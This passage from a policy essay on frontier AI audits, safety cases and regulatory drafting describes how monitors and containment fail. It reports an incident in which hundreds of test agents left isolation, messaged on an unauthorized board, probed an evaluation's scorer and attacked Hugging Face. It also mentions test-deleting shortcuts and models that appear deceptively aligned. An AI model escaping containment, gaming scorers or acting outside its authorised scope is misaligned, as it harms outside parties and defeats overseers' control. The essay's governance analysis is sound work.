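They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is already in use. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

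Under AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements on trust. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Under AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could report that they had reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, but they would still assume that nobody was actively deceiving them.

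Even AAL-4 would not certify that a model will behave safely, because a company can be truthful about a model it does not understand. The sample conclusion for that level is that a company has complied with agreed limits on training models for dangerous capabilities. At AAL-3, the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. The levels therefore mostly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditors.

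Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would have more work if governments adopted it. They are also among the few with experience of such assessments, and they are unusually frank, for a proposal of this kind, about what each level would miss.

### What blocks the higher levels

AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to know that nobody has hidden anything important from them. This is difficult because small actions can have large consequences. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

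Auditors can partly remedy this by accounting for a company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 specialised chips, or 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs add up to 2.7 million, auditors have to find out whether the other 300,000 chip-days were idle time or a secret training run. This works only if they can trust the records of what each chip was doing, and methods for proving what a chip computed are still immature. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to employees who reveal hidden work.

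Auditors also need the information that a developer most wants to keep from competitors and spies. Arms control inspectors have faced the same problem, since proof that a country has dismantled a warhead can reveal how the warhead works. A developer could divide its secrets among several auditors or make them work on its premises. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about some data without revealing the data, but these proofs still need too much computing power to be practical at the scale of frontier AI. In a related trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep both the model and the test confidential, but they tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

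The pace of change also makes verification harder. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold, so someone has to monitor those conditions continuously. Speed is already a problem for AAL-2, which takes months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so an audit of one model might finish after the next had replaced it. Findings about security and management go out of date more slowly, which is another reason to audit the company.

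### What a safety case adds

An audit can produce many true findings without showing how they bear on safety. A safety case is supposed to make that connection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued early on that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not attack outside computers during training. It could argue that the model has no route to the internet and that, if the model found one, monitors would catch it before it did serious damage. The evidence might be the network settings, the results of attempts to break out, and records of how quickly staff responded to planted alerts.

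An assessor using a checklist could confirm that the firewall, the break-out test and the alert procedure are in place, and the developer would pass. A safety case also lets the assessor challenge the developer's argument that the system is safe. Even with every item in place, that argument fails if staff have up to an hour to stop an agent that can do serious damage in five minutes, or if the model can send a harmful file to an employee who has internet access. Because a safety case has to fit a particular system and its setting, it can cover hazards that the checklist's writers didn't think of.

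This flexibility lets the developer choose the claim and build the argument, but someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for decades.

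### A critique from safety engineers

Safety engineers call documents like the Nimrod safety case "paper safety". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, warn that safety cases for frontier AI could become paper safety too. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the AI literature for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, Feakins and colleagues would also want to know what the developer did about dangerous material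 in the training data, and whether it considered the risks of a new design before building it.

They also found cases with missing arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A low score on hacking tests supports that claim only if the tests resemble real attacks and the testers drew out the model's full abilities. Someone has to argue that both conditions hold, and an assessor needs to see that argument to challenge it.

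Frontier AI has no accepted standards for setting what engineers call derived safety requirements, which follow from an identified hazard. A car maker that has identified a hazard, such as brakes that apply themselves on a motorway, can use the international standard ISO 26262 to work out how serious it is and how rigorous the work on the relevant parts has to be. Its safety case can then show that it met requirements it didn't write. If an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, no accepted document helps the developer work out how many hours the safeguards must withstand expert attack. The developer has to invent the requirement as well as the proof that it has met it, and an assessor has nothing independent to compare them with.

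This last point is convincing. The comparison with aircraft engines is weaker, because engine designers know which decisions make an engine safe and AI developers mostly don't know which training decisions make a model safe. A full record of those decisions would help investigators after a failure, but would not by itself show that the decisions were good. The York researchers sketch their own safety case, which covers weapons-related capabilities and models that deceptively appear to share their developers' goals. It follows each hazard from development to monitoring after release. They draw its evidence from published research rather than an assessment of one real model, so it does not show that anyone could complete such a case convincingly.

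### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. This answers part of the York criticism, because developers would have to make the safety argument before the model is finished. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

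卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the guidelines in more detail. The case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

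An outside assessor could check much of this. They could confirm that the dissenting report exists, and test whether training really stops by planting an alert that everyone ignores. The guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to confirm that the safety case is valid. The dissenting report is a particularly good idea because it makes someone responsible for finding the flaws that the people who wrote the safety case have reason to overlook.

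By November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and that its requirements were slowing its releases. Thezvi was not sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

### Who can judge a safety case, and by what criterion?

Everyone with a veto in OpenAI's process works for OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's decisions, but it is part of the same organisation. These reviewers understand the models better than almost anyone else, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on the company's success. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that they can say no, but not how they would decide if a competitor were about to overtake the company.

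In Britain, nuclear operators need a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which also judges their safety cases. No AI regulator in Europe or the United States has both that power and enough specialists. An auditor could do part of the job by checking that the evidence is genuine, that the conclusion follows from it, and that the case covers the hazards other experts would list. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires a criterion, and frontier AI has no agreed one.

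British safety law requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues explain why AI needs a similar criterion. Risk assessors normally combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but the severity of ending humanity seems infinite, so any probability above zero would rule out every model. Cost-based reasoning avoids that result, but it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever weighs the costs. If the developer weighs them, it sets its own expenses against a danger that falls mostly on other people.

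OpenAI has since suggested that developers agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, for example whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. Until both are specified, two honest assessors could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether training should continue.

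### What an audit law asks the auditor to conclude

An audit can check whether a developer followed its own framework or whether its models are safe. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Singer and colleagues describe Illinois's framework as similar to California's SB 53, under which a developer must follow the rules it has published for itself. An audit under such a law would most naturally assess whether the developer followed those rules. To assess safety, an auditor would need a standard to judge against, and Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive ones.

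An adherence audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks, so if a company promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor may have nothing to report. The result also depends on which document the auditor uses. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, so an auditor who checked only the company's separate legal framework could find no violations even if the company had dropped those practices.

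Two Californian bills concerned the auditors themselves. SB 813, as debated in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify how developers manage risk. This comes closer to a judgement about safety, but the private bodies would have had to supply most of the standard themselves. An early version also gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, dealt with who may audit AI rather than what auditors must conclude. It would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

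### Who would do the audits?

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2 audits. If 15 companies each paid $1 million a year for one, the total would be $15 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI companies. An audit team needs experts in AI evaluation, computer security, company management and sometimes biology. Many of those who know frontier models well own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let other specialists contribute if they disclose their shares. They would also train academic researchers as auditors. Because a small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, they would protect auditors who act in good faith from being sued.

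Auditors of frontier AI developers would find it hard to stay independent because they would have so few clients. In financial auditing, regulators become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and a firm that audited only frontier AI developers would almost certainly exceed that. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the danger of auditors depending heavily on large clients, and the United States responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could repeat an audit with the same access as the original auditor and withdraw that auditor's accreditation. They also want to move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, but they leave the alternative to further research.

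In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a long period instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks. They could see decisions as people make them, notice when practice departs from the documents, and keep up with new models. US regulators use a similar arrangement at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants.

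Those inspectors work for the state, though, and a bank cannot remove them. If evaluators find something embarrassing at an AI developer that invited them voluntarily, the developer can withdraw the invitation or narrow their access. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may also start to see problems as the staff see them. Evaluators who can only complain to the company add expertise but not much accountability, so it matters a lot whether they can publish their findings, or at least report them to a government, without the company's permission.

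### Do audits only certify paperwork?

Critics of audits can point out that an outsider can verify mostly documents and procedures, and that a dangerous model may have perfect documents. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case before the 2006 crash, Enron had a clean opinion from its auditors before it collapsed, and most of the activities in the EU mapping study are controls. Companies also tend to optimise whatever an auditor measures, so a new audit duty may mainly produce better records.

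Auditors can check for failures of ordinary procedure and engineering, which played a large part in the incidents of 2026. An auditor who asked the UK's AI Security Institute how it monitored its evaluations live would have learned within minutes that it had no system designed for this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment meant to contain them, and a team hired to attack that environment might have found the way out first. Neither check requires predicting how a model will behave.

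This reply works only for audits that include direct tests. An auditor learns something about the real system by attacking the containment, planting false alerts and picking which evaluations to repeat. If the auditor only reads the containment policy and interviews the person who wrote it, the audit certifies paperwork, as the critics say. The records still have some value, because a company that has told an auditor in writing that a safeguard was running will find it harder to claim a misunderstanding later.

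Audits could still do harm if people expect too much from them. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with a public that takes a clean report as proof of no fraud. A hospital choosing an AI model could just as easily read "audited" as "safe". Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to state in every report the assurance level and what they left out. After an AAL-1 audit, the hospital would then learn that the auditors had taken much of what the company said on trust.

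## Which clauses should be mandatory, and which should stay guidance?

A committee that knows what an assessor can verify still has to decide how precisely to word each clause and whether developers may depart from it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the wording as a choice between principles and rules. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. One of its AI principles is that frontier systems should be safe and secure. One of its rules would require developers to fine-tune every model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

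Police can easily enforce a 70 mph speed limit with a camera, and drivers know in advance what they may do. But the limit forbids driving at 75 mph on an empty motorway and allows 70 mph in fog. A rule requiring a "reasonable speed" fits both situations, though someone has to judge each case, and the driver and the officer may disagree.

In frontier AI, as elsewhere, specific rules are easier to check than principles, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes. Principles let companies invent better safeguards, which is valuable because companies have most of the expertise, but they also let companies interpret the principles in their own favour.

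How specific a clause is doesn't determine how binding it is. For example, "Testers should spend 20 days on each evaluation" is precise but only advisory, while the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks is legally binding but vague. Schuett and colleagues deliberately leave aside how binding clauses are, so their analysis is most useful for showing which clauses a drafter could write precisely enough to enforce.

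### Nine practices at three levels

Schuett and colleagues consider legislation, regulation (rules issued by a government agency) and voluntary standards. Each level normally adds detail to the one above. They set an upper limit on how specific a clause should be by asking how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' interests match the public's. They then decide who should write the detail, based mainly on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, and whose interests are closest to the regulation's purpose.

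They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit:

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies on dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing them |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Companies, because the best elicitation differs between models |
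| Reporting to governments and the public | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software faults, looser for faults in models | Regulators for software, and standards bodies and companies for models |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Rather specific | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
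| Research on risks | Abstract | Government institutes for the subjects, researchers for the methods |
| Preventing misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies for the objectives, companies for the methods |
| Control of training data | Abstract | Companies, though standards bodies could recommend practices |

Schuett and colleagues call the framework coarse and say they are substantially uncertain about the exact positions. The overall pattern is more reliable than any one row. The practices they would specify now mostly concern information and conventional software, while those they would leave abstract mostly concern the model itself. The first group is also generally easier for an assessor to verify, although they sorted the practices by asking what reduces risk rather than what an outsider can check.

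They recommend that the law first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts should watch closely how developers do this. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments should also urgently hire people who can judge what they see there. As good practice emerges, more of the principles should become rules.

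This advice depends on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong. One is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. This is plausible for bad practices, since an official can recognise a careless evaluation without being able to design a good one, but less plausible for borderline cases, where the official needs some criterion for what is good enough.

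### What legislators have done since

Legislators have mostly adopted the parts of this advice that require few resources. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets mandatory principles, and the Code of Practice adds detail that experts can revise. Schuett and colleagues proposed close oversight to compensate for vague duties, but the AI Office has few safety staff and does not license models.

California wrote fairly specific reporting duties, as Schuett and colleagues suggested, but it required developers to follow their own frameworks rather than to keep risk acceptable. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk, which would have made a principle mandatory, but the final law dropped it. China set numerical pass marks for chatbots' answers, although Schuett and colleagues had advised against detailed evaluation rules even in voluntary standards.

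As a result, developers in Europe and the United States have much of the freedom of principle-based regulation without the supervision that was meant to go with it. More precise clauses would partly make up for the missing supervision, because a small office can enforce them. But a committee can write precise clauses only where it has a method to specify.

### Methods that nobody has agreed on

Many methods for managing frontier AI risk are still missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., April 2026) lists unresolved problems at every stage from planning to mitigation and sorts them into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to apply what people already agree on. A committee could use these types as a rough guide to which clauses should be mandatory, since a mandatory clause can make companies apply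 a known practice but cannot create a scientific consensus.

Deciding whether to use a new model inside the company before its release is a problem of application. Some researchers suspect that most developers have no formal procedure for these decisions. A standard could require a named executive to approve internal use in writing, which would need no new measurement. Ziosi and colleagues also place the independence of outside assessors in this category, although who should pay them is still unsettled.

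How much access assessors need is an unresolved scientific question. Studies suggest that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks. But deeper access could expose a developer's trade secrets, and testers may want to keep their own methods from the developer. A clause requiring "adequate access" would only hide this disagreement. Researchers also have not agreed on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve.

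The conflict with established risk management is clearest in how companies set their limits. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO 14971 on medical devices. Product safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. The companies mostly describe a worrying capability and list the safeguards it would trigger, without saying how likely or severe the resulting harm would be, or why they set the limit there.

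Readers therefore cannot tell whether a "high" threshold for cyberattacks represents the same risk as a "high" threshold for biological weapons in the same framework, let alone in a competitor's. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Companies have revised some of the AI frameworks since the comparison, but Ziosi and colleagues described the same difficulty in 2026.

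Some developers measure only how much risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten models that each reach this limit, the risk has grown by 63%, even though every model passed. No one has settled how to combine different risks, either. If a model's cyberattack risk is acceptable but its manipulation risk is not, a developer might argue that reducing the first makes up for the second. Safety engineers in other fields sometimes accept such trade-offs, but the AI frameworks rarely address them.

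The companies have contributed useful ideas too. Microsoft and Anthropic start with a quicker check for signs of dangerous capability and run a full assessment only if it finds some. General risk management standards rarely include such triggers. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues want future standards to combine the companies' methods with the older standards' emphasis on explaining them. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the tests themselves would need to be in a document that a committee could revise much sooner.

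### Require only what someone can verify

Because verification methods have gaps, people disagree about what to make mandatory. The most cautious position is to require only what an assessor can verify today. If a mandatory clause cannot be checked, a careful company spends money trying to comply with it, while a careless one only claims to comply. Customers see the same certificate from both and eventually learn to ignore it. The ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable guards against this.

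Critics reply that a developer could meet every clause of such a standard and still have a dangerous model. The IAEA made its clauses on safety culture mandatory, although inspectors can verify little about compliance with them.

Defenders of the cautious position can keep the larger aims as principles, since they object only to presenting them as requirements. They can also point out that an assessor can verify much more than paperwork, for example by planting a false alert or attacking a firewall. These arguments defend the rule well for technical standards, but less well for statutes. After an accident, a court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably even if nobody wrote a test in advance, as courts have long done in negligence cases.

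### Require safety and make the developer prove it

A second position is that the law should require a safe outcome and leave the developer to prove that its model achieves it. The developer knows the model best, profits from it and can decide not to release it. If nobody can show that a model is safe, it seems fairer for the developer to bear the consequences than the public. Legislators would also not have to choose between technical methods they don't understand.

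Car safety shows how well this can work with a good test. US crash rules specify the speed, the barrier and the maximum injury readings from a crash-test dummy, and manufacturers decide how to build the car. The rules are precise about the result and flexible only about the means, although Schuett and colleagues give crash testing as an example of principle-based regulation. AI developers have no equivalent instrument for measuring harm.

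The main difficulty with the position is that nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model will almost never cause a disaster. A test of feasible length falls far short of proof, even if it finds no failures. A regulator who took the duty literally would have to refuse every model, while one who applied it loosely might approve whichever company wrote the most persuasive safety case. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology whose risks are numerous and badly defined, and warn of a false sense of safety.

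The developer could make the burden manageable by first proving something narrower, for example that a model cannot do serious damage when 50 vetted people use it on computers without internet access. To open it to 5,000 companies, the developer would need a new argument, supported by what it had learned from the first 50 users. Similarly, under the IAEA's draft advice on unfamiliar reactors, tighter operating limits can compensate for missing knowledge.

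This is probably the best long-term arrangement for the most capable models, but it needs an authority that can refuse permission, as British nuclear regulation does. Without one, the public bears the uncertainty, whatever the statute says about the burden of proof.

### Require disclosure first

The third position, which underlies California's SB 53, is that developers should have to report what they do and what goes wrong, with stricter clauses written later. The best argument for it is that a mistake would do little harm. If a reporting duty proved useless, a legislature could repeal it and companies would have lost some staff time, whereas a mistaken rule about training could affect every model for years.

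A report doesn't stop anything, and it may not even provide much evidence. Ziosi and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary contributions and do not work well together, that developers publish little about how people use their models, and that reports of safety evaluations often lack detail. If companies all describe their tests differently, a legislator will not learn much more from ten reports than from one.

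Legislators can fix part of this by prescribing the format of reports. Anthropic's three incidents came from a review of more than 140,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. Without the number of runs, nobody could have told whether three was a lot. The law could require each report to state the number of runs, the harness, the tools available to the model and the method of finding incidents. Because the plan is staged, the law would also need a review date.

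Requiring disclosure first is sensible where evidence is thin, but the evidence is stronger for some clauses than for others. We already know that an agent can use an open route to the internet, so waiting for more evidence before requiring developers to close such routes would be hard to defend.

### Write specific technical rules early

The fourth position is to write detailed technical rules now, even if some turn out to be wrong. Competition gives developers a reason to spend less on safety than the public would want, and their lawyers will interpret vague duties to allow this. A precise rule binds every competitor equally. It also suits a regulator with few staff, because a network setting is easier to check than a developer's claim to be at the state of the art.

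If a legislature had made RLHF compulsory in 2024, every developer would have had to keep using it. Yet Schuett and colleagues noted that year that newer techniques, which act on a model's internal representation of harmful behaviour, might be better at making models refuse harmful requests. A rule meant to make models safer could therefore have delayed the adoption of a better method.

American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules too. Schuett and colleagues recount that these rules did not prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979, and that many people considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulator moved towards principles. The US military had developed nuclear technology, so the government initially knew more about it than industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

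Supporters of early rules can reply that a government agency could set the details and give each one an expiry date, so that correcting a mistake would not need a new statute. They could also limit the rules to subjects that engineers already understand, such as access rights, network isolation and logs. With those limits, the case for early rules is strong, but it remains weak for training methods and benchmark pass marks, where a committee would mostly be guessing.

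### One principle written five ways

How these arguments apply depends on the kind of clause. Take the principle that a model acts only within the scope its operators authorised. A committee could turn it into four kinds of requirement or into guidance:

| Version | Clause | Can an assessor confirm that a developer conforms? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An agent shall take no action outside the written scope of its task. | No, because good behaviour so far does not rule out a breach tomorrow |
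| Test | In 3,000 different tasks from a bank that the assessor keeps secret, each with an opportunity to exceed the scope, the agent shall never exceed it. | Yes, if the clause also fixes the model version, the harness and the scoring |
| Process | Before each run, a named employee shall list the systems, accounts and actions the agent may use. Someone outside the team shall review the logs every day and record the findings. | Yes, from the records, though they show little about how careful the reviewer was |
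| Containment | The computers that run the agent shall refuse every connection, account and channel between agents that is missing from the list. | Yes, by inspecting the settings and attacking them |
| Guidance | Developers should give an agent the fewest permissions it needs, and should train it to ask when the scope is unclear. | There is nothing to confirm, since a developer may choose another way |

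All the versions need someone to state the scope. Suppose an operator tells an agent to make a failing payment test pass, and the agent traces the fault to another team's service, which it can access, and repairs it. One operator might be grateful and another might call it an intrusion, and the instruction doesn't specify whether the repair is allowed. The other requirements therefore depend on the written list in the process clause, which has to come first.

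Under the verifiability rule, the outcome clause should not be a requirement in a standard. It could still be useful in a statute, since a regulator could impose a fine for a breach recorded in last month's logs without predicting the agent's behaviour next month.

The test clause is verifiable, and 3,000 independent tasks without a failure would support a failure-rate limit of about one in 1,000. But that limit holds only for tasks like those in the task bank, and only if the agent does not recognise that it is being tested.

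The containment clause is verifiable and acts directly on the hazard, but it controls only where an agent can act, not what it does there. An agent with permission to edit the payment code could make the failing test pass by deleting the test, and a firewall would not prevent this. The committee would also have to decide what happens after a connection is refused. Stopping the run each time would be safest, but it would also stop many harmless runs, because ordinary software often tries to contact outside servers for updates.

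Security engineers have for decades advised giving a system only the permissions it needs. This is good advice, but it would make a poor requirement because two competent engineers could disagree about the minimum for a complicated task.

### Which version would have protected Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

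In an independent investigation published the same month, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents clearly broke the outcome version. If it had been law, a regulator would have had grounds to penalize OpenAI without first arguing about whether its precautions were state of the art. The law might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, but it would not itself have blocked any connections.

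The test version would probably have helped least. A committee would most likely have written it for one agent at a time, but this failure involved hundreds of agents working together. Ziosi and colleagues report that most assessments still examine models in isolation and that multi-agent tests are underdeveloped. The agents were trying to understand a scorer, so they evidently knew there was one, but they still behaved badly. Evaluation awareness can therefore lead to bad behaviour in a test as well as hide it.

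The process version could have limited the damage. The attack lasted three days, so a daily log review would have been due at least twice before it ended. A reviewer who saw thousands of messages on an unsanctioned board would probably have stopped the run, or at least asked what the board was, provided the logs covered channels that nobody had planned for. Even a late review might have identified the agents before 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

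Containment would have been the most direct protection. If the computers had blocked every unlisted connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, even if they had still exchanged messages. But OpenAI had already intended to isolate them, so a clause repeating that intention would have changed nothing. If people who had not built the environment had attacked it before the run, using agents at least as capable as those inside, they might have found the gap.

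They might also have missed it. OpenAI strengthened its isolation after the attack, and in September another agent got through a different gap. Engineers can verify containment by ordinary methods, but those methods do not find every fault, and a more capable agent may find one that earlier agents missed. A containment requirement should therefore make developers repeat the attack for each new model. It should also require a second barrier and live monitoring, so that one mistake in the settings does not let an agent escape.

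None of the five versions would have applied to the breach if the duty began only when a company released its model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often run inside the company first, with little outside scrutiny. For this hazard, a clause that applies from the first time a model runs with tools would protect more people than a better-worded one that applies from release.

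### A tier for each type of clause

A standard can strengthen a clause by turning guidance into a requirement or by making a vague requirement precise. Making the clause compulsory by law is a separate decision. The case for legal force today is strongest for containment and incident reporting, because inspectors can check both and neither depends on an unsettled theory of how models behave.

The most debatable choice in the table is to leave named tests as guidance, since they look like obvious candidates for requirements. Developers would still have to test for the listed dangers, explain their choice of methods and report the results, and the committee could replace a faulty test without rewriting the requirement. A committee that wanted a firmer text could put the tests in a Technical Specification, which allows provisional "shall" clauses.

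| Type of clause | Tier it suits today | Evidence that would justify moving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, access rights, logs and shutdown | Requirement, from the first run with tools | For a fixed minimum of attack time: results from several developers on how long skilled teams take to find gaps |
| Incident reports and counts of test runs | Requirement, in a set format | For shorter deadlines or more detail: cases in which earlier or fuller reports would have prevented harm |
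| Written scope, daily review of logs, named decision-makers | Requirement | For minimum staffing or hours: data showing that better-staffed reviews catch more planted faults |
| Outside assessment | Requirement that it takes place, with guidance on how much access to give | Trials showing which level of access lets assessors find faults that someone planted |
| Named tests for dangerous capabilities | Guidance, under a requirement to test and report | Matching results from independent laboratories, and scores that help to predict real incidents |
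| Pass marks for honesty or staying within scope | Guidance | Tests that models cannot tell from real use, and evidence that passing models cause fewer incidents |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Requirement to set and justify them, with guidance on the levels | An agreed way to turn a test score into a probability and severity of harm |
| Safety cases | Requirement to write one and have it challenged, with guidance on what is sufficient | Independent reviewers who reach the same verdict on the same case, and an agreed criterion of acceptable risk |
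| Training methods and control of training data | Guidance | Comparisons across developers showing that a method reduces harmful behaviour outside tests |
| No serious harm, and no action outside the authorised scope | Principle in a standard, possibly a duty in a statute | A method that predicts behaviour on untested inputs, or enough monitored use to support the claimed failure rate |
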